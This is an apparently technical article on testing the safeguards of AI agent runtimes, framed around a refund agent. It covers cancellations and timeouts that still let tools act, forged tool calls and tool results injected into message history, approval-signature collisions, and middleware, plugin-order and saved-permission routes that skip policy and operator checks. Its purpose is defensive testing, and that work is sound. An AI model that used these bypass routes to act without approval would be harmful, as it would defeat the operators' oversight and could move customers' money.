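started, proceed, finished = Event(), Event(), Event()
log = []

def issue_refund():               # runs on a worker thread
    started.set()
    proceed.wait(timeout=5)       # at most five real seconds
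    log.append("refund paid")
    finished.set()

run = runtime.start()
started.wait(timeout=5)
run.cancel()                      # returns when the caller sees the stop
log.append("caller saw the stop")
proceed.set()
finished.wait(timeout=5)
```

The test holds the tool just before its commit point, cancels the run and then lets the tool continue. If the log contains only the stop, the cancellation worked. If the refund comes after the stop, the runtime has broken the contract. If the refund comes first, the runtime made the caller wait until the tool had finished, so the contract holds but the cancellation prevented nothing. The test waits at the end to give a leftover thread time to log its refund. Without that wait, the test could end too early and pass.

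Khan's results depended largely on how the tool ran:

| Runtime | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, purely asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late action | No action | Late action |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late action | No result | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late action | No action | Late action |
| OpenAI's agent kit | Late action | No action | No late action from asynchronous tools; refuses timeouts on synchronous ones |
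| CrewAI | Late action | No result | Action lands, then the caller learns of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Late action | Late action |

Python cancels an asynchronous function by raising an exception at a point where the function waits for something. Unless the function catches the exception and carries on, it never reaches the code that pays the refund. A blocking function on a worker thread has no such points, and Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside. Cancelling the run only stops the runtime from waiting for the thread, which carries on and pays the refund.

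JavaScript on Node can't interrupt a promise, its usual form of asynchronous work. LangGraph.js accepts an abort signal and reports that the run has stopped, but the tool finishes anyway unless its own code checks the signal. A developer who moves an agent from Python to Node could therefore lose working cancellation even if the workflow stays the same.

LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run in the versions Khan tested, so he set a deadline in the surrounding program. Their results in the timeout column therefore reflect a common way of using the frameworks, not the failure of a built-in feature. CrewAI has a timeout but reports it to the caller only after the tool has finished, so a caller that sets a five-second limit on a one-minute payment still waits a minute. LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test, although one of its users had reported a workflow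 that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

OpenAI's kit raises an error if a developer attaches a timeout to a synchronous tool. The error occurs while the program is setting up the tool, so the developer finds the problem before any customer does, and a test only needs to assert that the error occurs. This protection doesn't extend to cancellation, as cancelling a run in the same kit still left a worker thread able to act.

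The documentation for PraisonAI, an agent framework, describes a wrapper that runs each synchronous tool on a background thread, returns a "tool_timeout" error when the time is up and abandons the thread. If that thread is issuing a refund, the model may reasonably request the refund again after the error, and the customer may get two refunds. A scripted model can reproduce this by repeating the request after the error.

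### What a fake clock cannot stop

A fake clock tests what the runtime decides when time passes, but it doesn't affect a real thread. If the refund tool has a 30-second limit and the test advances the clock by 31 seconds, the runtime reports a timeout while the worker thread is still waiting at `proceed`. To find a late refund, the test has to release that thread after the timeout and check the log again. A test whose recording tool returns immediately never has a thread in progress, so it would miss every late action in Khan's table.

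Mixing fake time with real work can also cause false alarms. If the fake clock jumps 31 seconds while a real tool is running a two-millisecond job, the runtime reports a timeout that would not occur in production. Temporal's automatic mode prevents this by not fast-forwarding timers while activities are running, so a test with a slow real activity stays slow.

A check directly before the payment can stop a late thread from paying, as SoundGate does when it refuses submissions from a cancelled run. But no check in the runtime can recall a request that has already been sent. If the caller sees the cancellation after the tool requests the payment but before the bank transfers the money, Khan's contract holds, but the money still moves after the cancellation.

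A fake payment service can reproduce this by holding the request until the run has stopped and then accepting it. The test should require the runtime to report the refund as unknown until it has queried the service, and then as paid. If the runtime reports the refund as cancelled, a staff member may well issue it again.

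## Can a test show that no route to a tool avoids the check?

Each test so far sends a refund to the dispatcher along one route and checks what happens. A denial is one observation about that route. The shop needs to know that a refund can't go out on any route without a policy decision.

This is complete mediation, the condition on which SoundGate's protection depends. In the notation of Khan's contract, where C(e) is the set of times at which an effect e executes, it means that:

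for every run, every gated effect e and every t in C(e), there is an earlier decision, specific to this execution, that allows e.

So a decision on the first attempt doesn't cover a retry, and a decision about 40 euros doesn't cover a payment of 400.

Complete mediation means that every route to a tool passes through the check. It is a safety property, so a single unchecked tool call disproves it. Passing tests can't prove it, because it covers routes the tester may not know about. More runs don't help either, because the rule of three only limits how often a fault occurs in runs like those already made. A route that none of those runs could take may fail every time.

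A missing refund is also weak evidence that the policy made a decision, because something else may have stopped the payment. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, a November preprint, separate three requirements, each stricter than the one before:

- No prohibited action executes.
- In addition, the policy decides before any covered action executes.
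- In addition, the policy evaluates every request, even one that a person or another control rejects.

If staff reject a refund before the policy has evaluated it, only the strictest requirement fails. If a harmless refund goes out without a policy decision, no prohibited action has executed, but mediation is incomplete. A test can tell these cases apart only if it logs the policy's decisions as well as the dispatcher's calls and matches them call by call.

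### Tool calls that no model requested

In August 2026, two security researchers disclosed that agent products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web-hosting company Vercel had accepted data formatted like a tool call without proof that a model turn had produced it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the faults differed, and the companies had already released fixes for the affected products.

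These products failed to verify where the call came from (its provenance). A scripted model placed above the dispatcher would not have exercised the faulty paths, because it delivers every tool call in a model reply, where the provenance is always correct. To test provenance, the tester needs a scripted model that never requests a refund and a refund call that arrives some other way. Each vendor's repair suggests such a test.

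AWS repaired its service by validating requests on the server. As AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains, the server now rejects a tool call that a caller has written into the final message, before the request reaches the agent's loop. The matching test is short:

```
model   = ScriptedModel([ text "How can I help?" ])
request = conversation ending in a tool call written by the caller

response = service.handle(request)

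assert response is a validation error
assert model.requests == []
assert dispatcher.log == []
```

A control case sends the same conversation with ordinary text at the end and passes only if there is one model request. The test has to call the service's public interface, because starting at the runtime would skip the validation.

That repair covers only the managed service. AWS changed the documentation instead of the code for the open-source Strands kit, on which the researchers say the service is built. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* tells developers to build an agent's history from their own application, since the agent treats it as trusted. A Python developer who must accept history that a caller can influence should remove tool calls from the end of that history until the last message contains none.

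The shop would then have to test its own filter. One test history should end with two messages that each contain only a tool call, because a filter that checks only once would remove the last message and leave the other at the end. The filter would still leave forged tool results elsewhere in the history. For example, a false record that the courier confirmed the damage could lead the model to request a refund, and that request would have valid provenance.

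Google's repair concerns confirmations in its Agent Development Kit. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists three checks that the kit had lacked. It did not verify that the agent had the tool, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call in the history. A test can start with a valid confirmation and change one thing at a time:

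| Change to the confirmation of a 40-euro refund | Refunds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The amount is 400 euros | 0 |
| The tool belongs to another agent | 0 |
| The tool doesn't require confirmation | 0 |
| No model reply contains the original call | 0 |

In the row for a tool that doesn't require confirmation, the fixture registers a version of the refund tool without that requirement. If a test changed the tool and the amount together, a runtime that compared only the tool names would pass. According to The Hacker News, the same Google release also rejects tool calls in messages written by users, so the test derived from AWS's repair applies to that release too.

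Vercel repaired a relay that passes tool requests from an agent's sandbox to the host machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the relay now requires a short-lived, one-time authorization that exactly matches the tool name and input in a model event the relay has observed. NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* describes the same repair for a second Vercel package.

Most of the terms in that description need their own test. The tester lets the scripted model request one refund, then sends the relay three requests it should refuse: one with a different amount, one sent after the injected clock passes the time limit, and one that repeats a request the relay has already accepted. The relay should also refuse a request sent when no model turn has occurred. As a control, the model requests the same order lookup in two separate turns. Both lookups should run because each turn creates its own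 authorization, but a relay that records only names and inputs might wrongly refuse the second.

### Matching an approval to its call

A related problem arises when an approval passes through a browser. In the standard chat setup of Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building agents, the server does not store the conversation between requests. It rebuilds the history, including any approvals, from what the browser sends.

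AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* describes an optional secret that the server uses to sign its approval requests so it can recognise them later. The signature covers the tool's name, the call's identifier and the arguments. When the approval comes back, the server verifies the signature, checks the arguments against the tool's schema and evaluates the policy again. If the policy now denies the call, the server blocks it even if the signature is valid. Vercel added these schema and policy checks in a June 2026 release.

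AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* lists common reasons for refusing an approval, several of which make useful test cases. Negative tests can cover a missing signature and arguments that someone changed after signing. The server also refuses an approval if its secret has changed since it signed the request. This can block a refund that staff approved in good faith, so a test should change the secret while an approval is pending and check that staff learn of the failure.

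The secret is optional, and without it the server accepts unsigned approvals. A suite that always sets a secret would pass even if the shop forgot to set one in production. The test should load the production configuration, with a test value in place of the real secret.

Signatures can also fail because of how the server combines the fields. An earlier version joined them with line breaks. Write ⏎ for a line break. A tool named "a⏎b" with the identifier "c" then produced the same text as a tool named "a" with the identifier "b⏎c":

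a⏎b⏎c.

The same signature was therefore valid for two different calls. The encoding must be injective, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. Vercel switched to JSON, which escapes line breaks inside a field so they can't be mistaken for separators.

A property-based test can generate pairs of different calls and check that their encodings differ. Its generator has to include line breaks and quotation marks in the fields, because ordinary names would not have revealed the fault. The new version also accepts old signatures if no field contains a line break. A second test can load an approval from before the upgrade and check that it still works.

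A valid signature shows only that the server issued this request for this call. It doesn't by itself limit how long an approval lasts or how often somebody can use it, so the tests for expiry and repeated approval still apply.

### The same denial on every route

Route testing begins with a list of routes to the tool. A developer can find many of them by searching the code for everything that calls the dispatcher or a tool function, and more by reading each plugin's documentation. The tester then attempts the same forbidden refund on every route on the list.

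| Route | How the test sends the refund | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | Application code calls the tool without the agent's loop | The check is in the loop, not at the tool |
| Sub-agent | The main agent delegates, and the sub-agent's script requests the refund | The sub-agent has no policy |
| Resumed run | A new process loads a run that paused before the shop banned refunds | The runtime relies on the old policy |
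| Batch | One reply contains an allowed lookup and the refund | Permission for one call covers the whole reply |
| Plugin | A plugin sends the run straight to the step that executes tools | The plugin jumps over the check |
| Retry | The first attempt fails, the shop bans refunds, and the runtime tries again | Retries start below the check |

The retry needs a policy that changes between attempts, because a runtime that denies the first attempt has nothing to retry. In the batch case, the lookup should still run. The rest of the test can be the same for every row:

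```
for route in routes:
    for decision in ["deny", "allow"]:
        fixture = fresh_fixture(route, decision)
        call = fixture.send_refund(order=1182, amount=40)

        if decision == "deny":
            assert fixture.completed_refunds == 0
        else:
            assert fixture.completed_refunds == 1

        assert fixture.policy_log has this decision for call
        assert no refund executed before its own policy decision
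```

The run with "allow" shows that the route reaches the tool. Without this run, the denial test would pass even if the developer had forgotten to give the sub-agent a refund tool. The assertion on the policy log catches routes where another control, rather than the policy check, stops the refund.

Some rows can be filled in from documentation before running the test. According to AI SDK's guide, its approval setting doesn't apply to tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, and sub-agent tools can't use it. A shop can cover the sub-agent by putting a check inside the refund tool. A recording dispatcher can't record calls to a tool on the provider's servers because they never pass through the shop's runtime. The shop would have to run that tool itself or rely on the provider's controls.

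### Eighteen workflows on LangChain's Deep Agents

Xia and colleagues ran a small version of such a route table on Deep Agents, LangChain's kit for agents that handle long tasks. They scripted the model and the operator but used the real approval code, storage and dispatch. The 18 workflows combined two review modes, three routes and three operator responses (approval, rejection and no answer).

In batched review, the runtime submits all the calls in a model turn for review together and records a rejection as a message. A router, the code that picks the next step, then reads the message history and withholds the rejected call. In per-call review, the runtime applies the decision at the point where the call executes.

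LangChain lets middleware, code that runs between an agent's steps, send a run directly to the step that executes tools, skipping the router. The researchers wrote middleware that jumped to that step either before or after the review.

| Review mode | Normal route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Per-call | Held in 3 of 3 workflows | Held in 6 of 6 |
| Batched | Held in 3 of 3 | Failed in 4 of 6 |

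Three of the failures came from jumping before the review, so the call executed before anyone could approve or reject it. The fourth came from jumping after the review, and the call executed even though the operator had rejected it. Deep Agents' own approval option, which uses batched review, executed a rejected call in both processes that Xia and colleagues tried.

A tester who used only the normal route would have seen six correct results and had no reason to prefer one mode over the other. In both modes, the runtime received and recorded the rejection. Batched review failed because the record protects a route only if code on that route reads it.

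These results don't show how often production agents make the jump, since the researchers supplied the middleware. But the jump is a documented feature, and a user had already reported that it caused rejected calls to run again. The shop could use per-call review, or forbid middleware that jumps and check for it whenever someone adds a plugin.

### Routes that open after a change of settings

A route table can also go out of date without any change to the code. Xia and colleagues tested DeepSeek Harness, an agent runtime from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with one plugin that checks file edits with a policy service and another that checks them with an operator. The runtime calls the plugins in the order they registered and stops at the first one that returns a final answer. If the operator's plugin comes first and the operator approves an edit, the policy plugin never receives it.

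The researchers put the policy plugin first in the list and confirmed that it evaluated an edit. They switched it from observing to enforcing, as its documentation describes. The runtime restarted the plugin and moved it to the end of the list. The policy evaluated none of the next five edits, and one of them, which the policy prohibited, went ahead after the operator approved it.

Switching the approval plugin off and on moved it behind the policy plugin, which then evaluated all five edits. The next change from observing to enforcing moved the approval plugin back in front. The final settings were the same in each case, so a test that only compares configuration files would not detect the problem. Both plugins remained active, and the policy plugin still blocked a forbidden read.

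The finished code also did not show whether the policy had been applied. In another experiment, a live model had to add a feature to a software project, and its code passed all 390 existing tests under two arrangements. After the switch, the policy decided all 44 of the model's relevant tool calls under one arrangement and none of the 19 under the other.

In OpenCode, a coding agent, a saved permission let edits bypass the policy check. The agent's review plugin evaluated only edits that still needed the operator's approval. When the operator answered "always" to one edit, OpenCode saved a rule that allowed later edits, so the plugin stopped reviewing them. In all four processes, the next edit went through even though the policy prohibited it. In two control processes, the operator answered "once" and the plugin kept checking edits against the policy.

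The plugin is documented as reviewing only requests that would otherwise lead to a question, so it worked as described. The mistake was relying on it as the only policy check. A published alternative that checks each call just before the tool runs caught the prohibited edit under the same saved rule. However, it allowed an edit that required operator review under the policy to run without a new question.

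Some repairs worked for one operation and failed for another. A modified DeepSeek plugin kept its place through the mode switch, but in fresh starts with enforcement already on, the policy again evaluated none of the five edits. Another repair asked the operator only after all the plugins had run, which kept the policy in the path through the switch. This worked with file access set to read-only, which made every edit need the host's approval, and it works only if no earlier plugin ends the chain.

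Even when a call reaches the policy, the policy may lack the facts it needs. Another DeepSeek plugin labels text from untrusted sources and restricts what the agent does while that text is relevant. Changing only where the plugin wrote its log restarted it, and it lost the labels. The researchers wrote a repair that kept the labels when the runtime replaced old messages with a summary, but a later restart erased them. A version that rebuilt the labels from the conversation history kept them through a summary followed by a restart.

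For the refund agent, the route table should therefore run after each operation that staff use, and after pairs of operations. With four operations, such as saving a permission, switching a mode, reloading a plugin and restarting the process, there are

1 + 4 + 4² = 21

histories of at most two operations. Six routes then give 126 denials, each with its control. Scripted tests can run that many on every code change, although a fault that needs three operations would still escape.

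Xia and colleagues chose their cases to show different ways runtimes combine their controls and keep state, and several of the releases were developer previews, so their results don't indicate how common these faults are. In nearly all the comparisons of policy coverage, no edit was in progress when they changed the settings, so a tester still has to try a change while a call is waiting.

### Closing routes that nobody has listed

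A developer can also build the system so that an unlisted route cannot reach the tool. If only one program can reach the payment service, the tester no longer has to find every path through the agent. The tester still has to determine whether that program checks every request it receives and whether anything else can reach the service.

The easiest structural check is a static search, which examines source code without running it. The tools Khan published with SoundGate include a static mediation linter. A basic search could list every function that uses the payment library, sends e-mail or writes to the database, and report those without a wrapper. The developer can test the search by adding an unwrapped refund function to a fixture and checking that the search reports it.

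A static search can miss code in other packages, tools on remote servers and tools that the program loads while running. General tools such as a command shell are especially hard to cover, because a command can contain a payment request that appears nowhere in the source. The search also can't show whether the check will work. On DeepSeek Harness, it would have found both plugins but not their order, which depended on when each one registered.

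A stronger measure is to give the payment credentials only to a single dispatcher. A plugin that calls the payment library directly then gets an authentication error. To test this, the developer sends a refund request from the plugin's process to a fake payment service that requires the credentials, and expects a refusal. The same request should succeed through the dispatcher. The test should start the processes as production does, because a program can inherit credentials from its environment even if they aren't in its code.

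Giving credentials only to the dispatcher doesn't prevent actions that need none, such as deleting a local file. It also doesn't stop an unchecked request that reaches the dispatcher. Vercel's relay had this kind of weakness, since code in the sandbox could get the host to use its tools without a matching model event. The dispatcher therefore still has to verify where each call came from and whether the policy allows it.

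Network rules can make the gate the only outside address that the agent's process can reach, so even a forgotten tool can't contact the payment service directly. Khan offers two ways to enforce this in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The test tries to connect to the payment service from the tool's process, checks that the attempt fails, and then sends an approved refund through the gate. It has to run in the production environment because a developer's laptop may not have the same rules.

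A network rule filters traffic by address, so it can't separate refunds from order lookups if both use the same payment service. Both then have to go through the gate, which distinguishes them. The rule also doesn't cover shared files, shared memory or local channels between processes. For example, an agent that can't reach the payment service might still save a refund request in a folder that another program checks every night to pay refunds. Khan says that closing such channels requires either placing the tool carefully or adding further operating system restrictions. He also leaves it to whoever deploys the gate to make sure that a recorded approval came from the operator.

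## How strong are the existing tests, and how faithful are their substitutes?

A shop can have a passing test for every stop control and still not know whether those tests would fail if a control broke. Programmers use line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score to estimate this. A three-line check of whether an approval has expired shows how the measures differ:

```
allowed = True
if now > expires:
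    allowed = False
```

Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests execute. If the approval expires at second 300, one test at second 400 executes all three lines. But that test doesn't include a valid approval, so it would also pass if the check refused everything. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach. The test at 400 reaches only one of the two outcomes, and a second test at 100 reaches the other.

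Both tests still pass if a developer changes `>` to `>=`, because the two versions differ only at exactly 300. Mutation testing finds such gaps by inserting small faults into copies of the program, called mutants. The tests kill a mutant if they all pass on the original program and at least one fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Suppose there are four mutants. Two replace `>` with `>=` or `<`, and the others swap `True` and `False` in the first or last line.

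| Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 400 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| At 100 and 400 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| At 100, 300 and 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At 100 and 400, without checking the result | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows why coverage alone is weak evidence. Tests can cover code and still pass when it is wrong.

### Ten open-source agents

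Xiong and colleagues applied all three measures to ten open-source agents in their October 2026 preprint. Each agent had at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a recent release and a test suite the researchers could run. Six of the ten write or review code.

The researchers focused on runtime code that depends on a model's output, because that code has to handle whatever the model returns. Their analysis program marks every call to a model as a source, then follows the output through assignments, function arguments and return values. It also includes code that runs only under a condition that depends on the output. It stops when it finds nothing new. In the refund agent, it would include the code that parses the amount, compares it with the limit and calls the payment tool, but not the code that opens the session file.

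On average, this code made up 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches. The table gives results only for this code.

| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent, for data science | 5% | 7% | 3.6% |
| Average of the ten | 44% | 41% | 33.6% |
| OpenClaw, general-purpose | 57% | 51% | 53.2% |
| Kimi Code, for programming | 93% | 83% | 70.9% |

RD-Agent had the lowest score on every measure and Kimi Code the highest. Even Kimi Code's tests missed 29% of the inserted faults.

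On average, about 38% of the mutants were in code that no test executed. Tests executed another 26% and still passed. They killed 34%, so they detected only a little over half of the faults in the code they ran. Catching the missed mutants would therefore take better assertions as well as more coverage.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers give too little attention to model-dependent code. The low scores support this, but the comparison with the rest of each project is less clear. Line coverage of the model-dependent code was below the project's overall figure in eight of the ten agents. Branch coverage was higher than the overall figure in six agents and less than two percentage points lower in the other four. Developers seem to test most of these agents lightly throughout.

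### Which decisions the tests reach

The researchers also randomly sampled 700 decisions from the model-dependent code. Tests reached every outcome of 25.6% of these decisions, only some outcomes of 24.6%, and no outcomes of 49.9%. Two annotators sorted the decisions in several ways, including by their role in the agent and by the kind of rule they apply.

| Decisions | Grouped by | Tests reached every outcome |
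|---|---|---|
| Policy guards | Rule | 15 of 30 |
| Handling of tool actions | Job | 63 of 165 |
| Handling of feedback | Job | 16 of 87 |
| Error recovery | Job | 9 of 51 |
| Orchestration | Job | 14 of 98 |

Of all the groups, policy guards did best and orchestration did worst. The two groups come from different ways of dividing the same 700 decisions, so a decision can belong to both. The sample has only 30 policy guards, so the 95% interval for their rate is wide, at roughly 33% to 67%. It still doesn't overlap the interval for orchestration, roughly 9% to 23%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

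Xiong and colleagues suggest that policy guards are easy to test because the policy is often a separate function. A test can replace that function with one that returns "allow" or "deny". This helps with testing denials, but such a test does not check the shop's own rule.

Pause and resume tests are harder to write. The study doesn't count pause and resume decisions separately, but many of them probably belong to orchestration, where the outcome depends on earlier steps and saved state. A test has to build that state before it can reach the decision. No test reached any outcome for 62 of the 98 orchestration decisions. A team that already has a few denial tests would therefore probably gain more from its first pause and resume tests than from more denial tests.

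Tests reached both outcomes of only 19% of the checks on a size or threshold. A rule that denies refunds above 100 euros is a check of this kind. As the expiry example shows, tests that reach both outcomes can still miss a wrong comparison sign unless one of them uses the exact limit.

### Contracts between components

All ten agents use mocks heavily, so replacing the model doesn't by itself lead to good tests. Xiong and colleagues looked for another explanation by comparing the tests of Kimi Code and OpenClaw.

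They found it in what they call agent-harness contracts, the rules that parts of a runtime rely on when they exchange data. For example, each tool result has to match the call that produced it, and a later decision may rely on state that an earlier step saved. If a fixture breaks such a rule, the test may stop in an error handler before reaching the code it was meant to check. It may also put the runtime into a state that can't occur in production.

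Kimi Code's shared test tools encode many of these rules. Helper functions build model replies with all the required fields, for both finished turns and tool calls. Scripted models reproduce valid sequences of replies, and small local servers stand in for the provider. A developer can therefore start from a valid setup and change one thing at a time.

OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks and fixtures, but they are less organised. One canned reply can test the normal path, but to reach a decision deep in the runtime, a developer has to set up matching callbacks, messages and saved state, then repeat much of that work for each variation.

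A comparison of two projects can't show that shared test tools caused the difference. OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code, and its scores are well above the average of the ten projects. An experiment with automatically generated tests gives better evidence.

### Generating tests that respect the contracts

Xiong and colleagues' HarnessTester looks for model-dependent code that no test reaches and uses an LLM to write tests for it. It prompts the LLM to keep data in the form the runtime expects, build any earlier state the code needs, and install each substitute where the code will use it. The LLM can also look up the definition of a class or function, for example to find which fields a tool call must have. HarnessTester runs the new tests, finds what is still uncovered and repeats.

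The researchers tried it on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the ten agents. They chose only bugs that the existing tests had missed. Each generator received the location of the bug but not its description or the fix. A bug counted as found if a generated test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, and a person confirmed that the test had exposed that bug.

| Generator | Bugs found, of 250 | False alarms | Cost |
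|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 |
| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 | $64.92 |
| Best general-purpose generators | 2 | 0 | $21.68 |

The first two rows differ only in support for contracts, so they are the best evidence that this support matters. HarnessTester cost $1.80 for each bug it found, compared with $10.84 for the general-purpose generators. But it missed 207 of the 250 bugs even with information about where to look, so a clean result from such a tool is weak evidence that the code is correct.

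Several false alarms came from fixtures that broke a contract. One test left a required command out of a tool call and expected a fallback that was not part of the agent's contract. Another passed an internet address in brackets to a function whose caller always removes the brackets first.

Xiong and colleagues then ran HarnessTester on 100 functions in each current codebase and found 122 bugs, of which 34 were already known. Developers confirmed 69 of the 88 new ones. Eleven of the other 19 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports.

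One confirmed bug affected Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It should replace passwords and other secrets with a placeholder when it saves its history. The code did this for text in a list but not for text in a nested list. The generated test put `token-123` in a nested list, saved the history and checked that the token was absent from the file. The test first had to build a valid action, model output and history entry around the token. A policy that searches a tool call's arguments for forbidden values could have the same gap, and the same kind of test would find it.

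In two hours, HarnessTester's tests killed 185 more of the 46,967 mutants in OpenClaw, the largest project, which raised its mutation score by only 0.39 percentage points. On SWE-agent, a much smaller coding agent, the score rose by 43 points.

### Controls without matching tests

Ten popular agents may not be typical. In September, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation, code, configuration and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars.

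| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team exercises | 78 (50%) |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5%) |

Controls were more common than tests of them. Of the 156 projects whose agents could send data or act over a network, 143 had some form of approval or authorization. Only 95 projects had any security or safety tests, so at least 48 had such a control but no such tests. The number with untested controls may be higher, because a project counts as having security tests even if none of them covers approval. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a separate study in which only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects covered security, performance and similar requirements.

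The approval and authorization category, however, is broad enough to include logins for a local API as well as pauses for a person's decision. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control or test was present, not whether it worked. They used an LLM to help find candidates and then checked them by hand, but did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed. Their counts help show what projects lack, but are weaker evidence of how safe those projects are.

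They recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test that fails if someone removes the approval, policy check or other required control. This is a practical standard for a stop control, and a developer can check it by removing the control and running the tests.

### Mocks that run but don't match

Developers increasingly have LLMs write substitutes. *Executable but Unfaithful* cites an analysis of over 1.2 million commits in which coding agents added mocks more often than people did. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined 2,168 repositories and cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o also created more mocks than developers did.

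The October preprint *Executable but Unfaithful* tests how good such mocks are. Its benchmark has 165 tasks from real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, the researchers removed the mock objects, stubbed replies and assertions about calls from a complete test suite. Six LLMs and three coding agents had to restore them.

Being able to run the tests and revise their work helped the coding agents produce tests that passed. DeepSeek on its own passed 86.5% of the Python test cases, while mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent built around the same model, passed 96%.

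The restored parts often differed from the originals. The researchers scored the match with F1, which combines the share of generated items that match the reference and the share of reference items that the model reproduced. In Python, mini-SWE-agent scored 81% for choosing which components to replace, but only 49% for the stubbed replies and 42% for the assertions about calls. The six LLMs without an agent averaged 68% for the replies and 72% for the assertions. The agents probably did worse on these two because they had the test result to guide them, and a test can pass with a wrong reply or a missing assertion.

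These scores are an imperfect measure of a stub's quality, because a stub can differ from the reference and serve the test just as well. People also wrote or extended the reference mocks for the study, so the scores measure agreement with careful developers' mocks rather than with the real component.

A payment example in the same paper shows how a missing assertion can hide a bug. A function asks a bank to authorize a charge of 150, trying up to three times but retrying only after a timeout. The faulty version keeps sending requests after a success. In the test, the stubbed bank times out once and then accepts. Both versions return "true", so a check of the result passes on both. Only an assertion that the bank received exactly two requests catches the faulty version's third request.

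### Contract tests

The surest way to find out whether a substitute matches the real component is to run the same tests against both. Programmers call these contract tests. For the shop's payment service, one might look like this:

```
def check_refunds(service):
    order = service.new_test_order(paid=40)
    first  = service.refund(order, amount=40, key="k1")
    repeat = service.refund(order, amount=40, key="k1")

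    assert first.status == "refunded"
    assert repeat.id == first.id
    assert service.total_refunded(order) == 40
    assert service.refund(order, amount=1, key="k2") is an error

check_refunds(FakePaymentService())       # on every code change
check_refunds(ProviderTestAccount())      # every night
```

Suppose the real service first returns "pending" and changes the status to "refunded" an hour later. The first assertion passes on the fake and fails on the test account. The developer then knows that every runtime test using this fake has skipped the pending state, when the customer's money has not yet moved.

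The nightly run needs a test account, a network connection and someone to investigate failures that turn out to be the provider's outages. It also can't use the injected clock, which has no effect on the provider's machines. If the real service deletes an idempotency key after 24 hours, the test has to wait 24 hours to observe this. A provider's test environment may also differ from its live service.

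*Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (Lee, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents MockMill, a tool that automates something close to a contract test. MockMill collects the replies and expected calls that developers have written into existing mocks, and an LLM uses them to write tests for the real component that the mocks replace. MockMill also repairs tests that don't run. A developer should review those repairs, because one might hide a mismatch between the mock and the real component that the test would have revealed. Lee and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

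A contract test for a scripted model can cover only the form of its replies, because a real model's choices vary. It can check that each tool call has an identifier, that the arguments arrive as text or as structured data, and that the reply gives the right reason for stopping.

### Recorded replies and typed builders

If a nightly call to the provider is too expensive, a developer can save one real reply of each kind and check the scripted replies against the saved ones. This costs almost nothing to run, but the saved replies go out of date when the provider changes its format. Recording also requires the real component to be working at the time. *Executable but Unfaithful* cites a finding that in 83% of tests with mocks, developers used the mock because the real component was unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up.

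A typed builder is a function that produces a complete, valid model reply from a few values, much like Kimi Code's helpers. For example, a test calls `refund_reply(order=1182, amount=40)`, and the builder adds the identifier, the encoding and the stop reason. If the provider changes its format, the developer updates one function instead of hundreds of tests. Until then, every test that uses the builder has the same outdated format. Checking the builder itself with a contract test or against a saved reply guards against this.

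A strict builder can also weaken tests because it produces only valid calls. A denial suite needs malformed calls, such as a refund with "400 euros" where a number belongs, so the developer needs a way to make one field invalid on purpose.

Whether a test is fair also depends on where the broken value enters the runtime. A real model can send almost anything, so a malformed reply from the provider is a fair test. But a function that runs after the parser may rightly assume that the amount is a number. If a test passes text directly to that function, the test can fail even though production is safe, as HarnessTester's test with the bracketed address did.

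### Faults aimed at the stop controls

General mutation tools change comparison signs and constants all over a program, and few of those changes affect a stop control. *Executable but Unfaithful* uses five more specific changes. Its researchers had found that ordinary assertions often caught the general tools' faults before the assertions about calls came into play. Each of the five corresponds to a way in which a refund runtime could fail:

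| Inserted fault | In the refund runtime | Assertion that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a call | Pays an approved refund twice | The log has exactly one refund |
| Change an argument | Pays 400 euros instead of 40 | The logged amount matches the approved one |
| Remove a call | Never consults the policy | The log stays empty when the policy denies |
| Add a forbidden call | Pays after a rejection | The log stays empty after a rejection |
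| Swap two calls | Pays, then consults the policy | The policy decision comes before the payment |

A developer can add faults for the other controls, such as a resumed run that ignores saved results, an expiry check with the wrong comparison operator, or a cancellation that never reaches the worker. Khan did this on a small scale by inserting five faults into SoundGate.

Testing only a short list of chosen faults saves time. If each mutant takes ten seconds to test, all 46,967 of OpenClaw's mutants would take more than five days on one machine, while 20 chosen faults would take a little over three minutes. The developer has to write those 20 by hand and revise them when the surrounding code changes. The tests also have to be deterministic, because a test that sometimes fails even without a fault can appear to have caught one that it missed.

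The method misses routes that have no control, because there is nothing to remove, so the shop still needs its route table.

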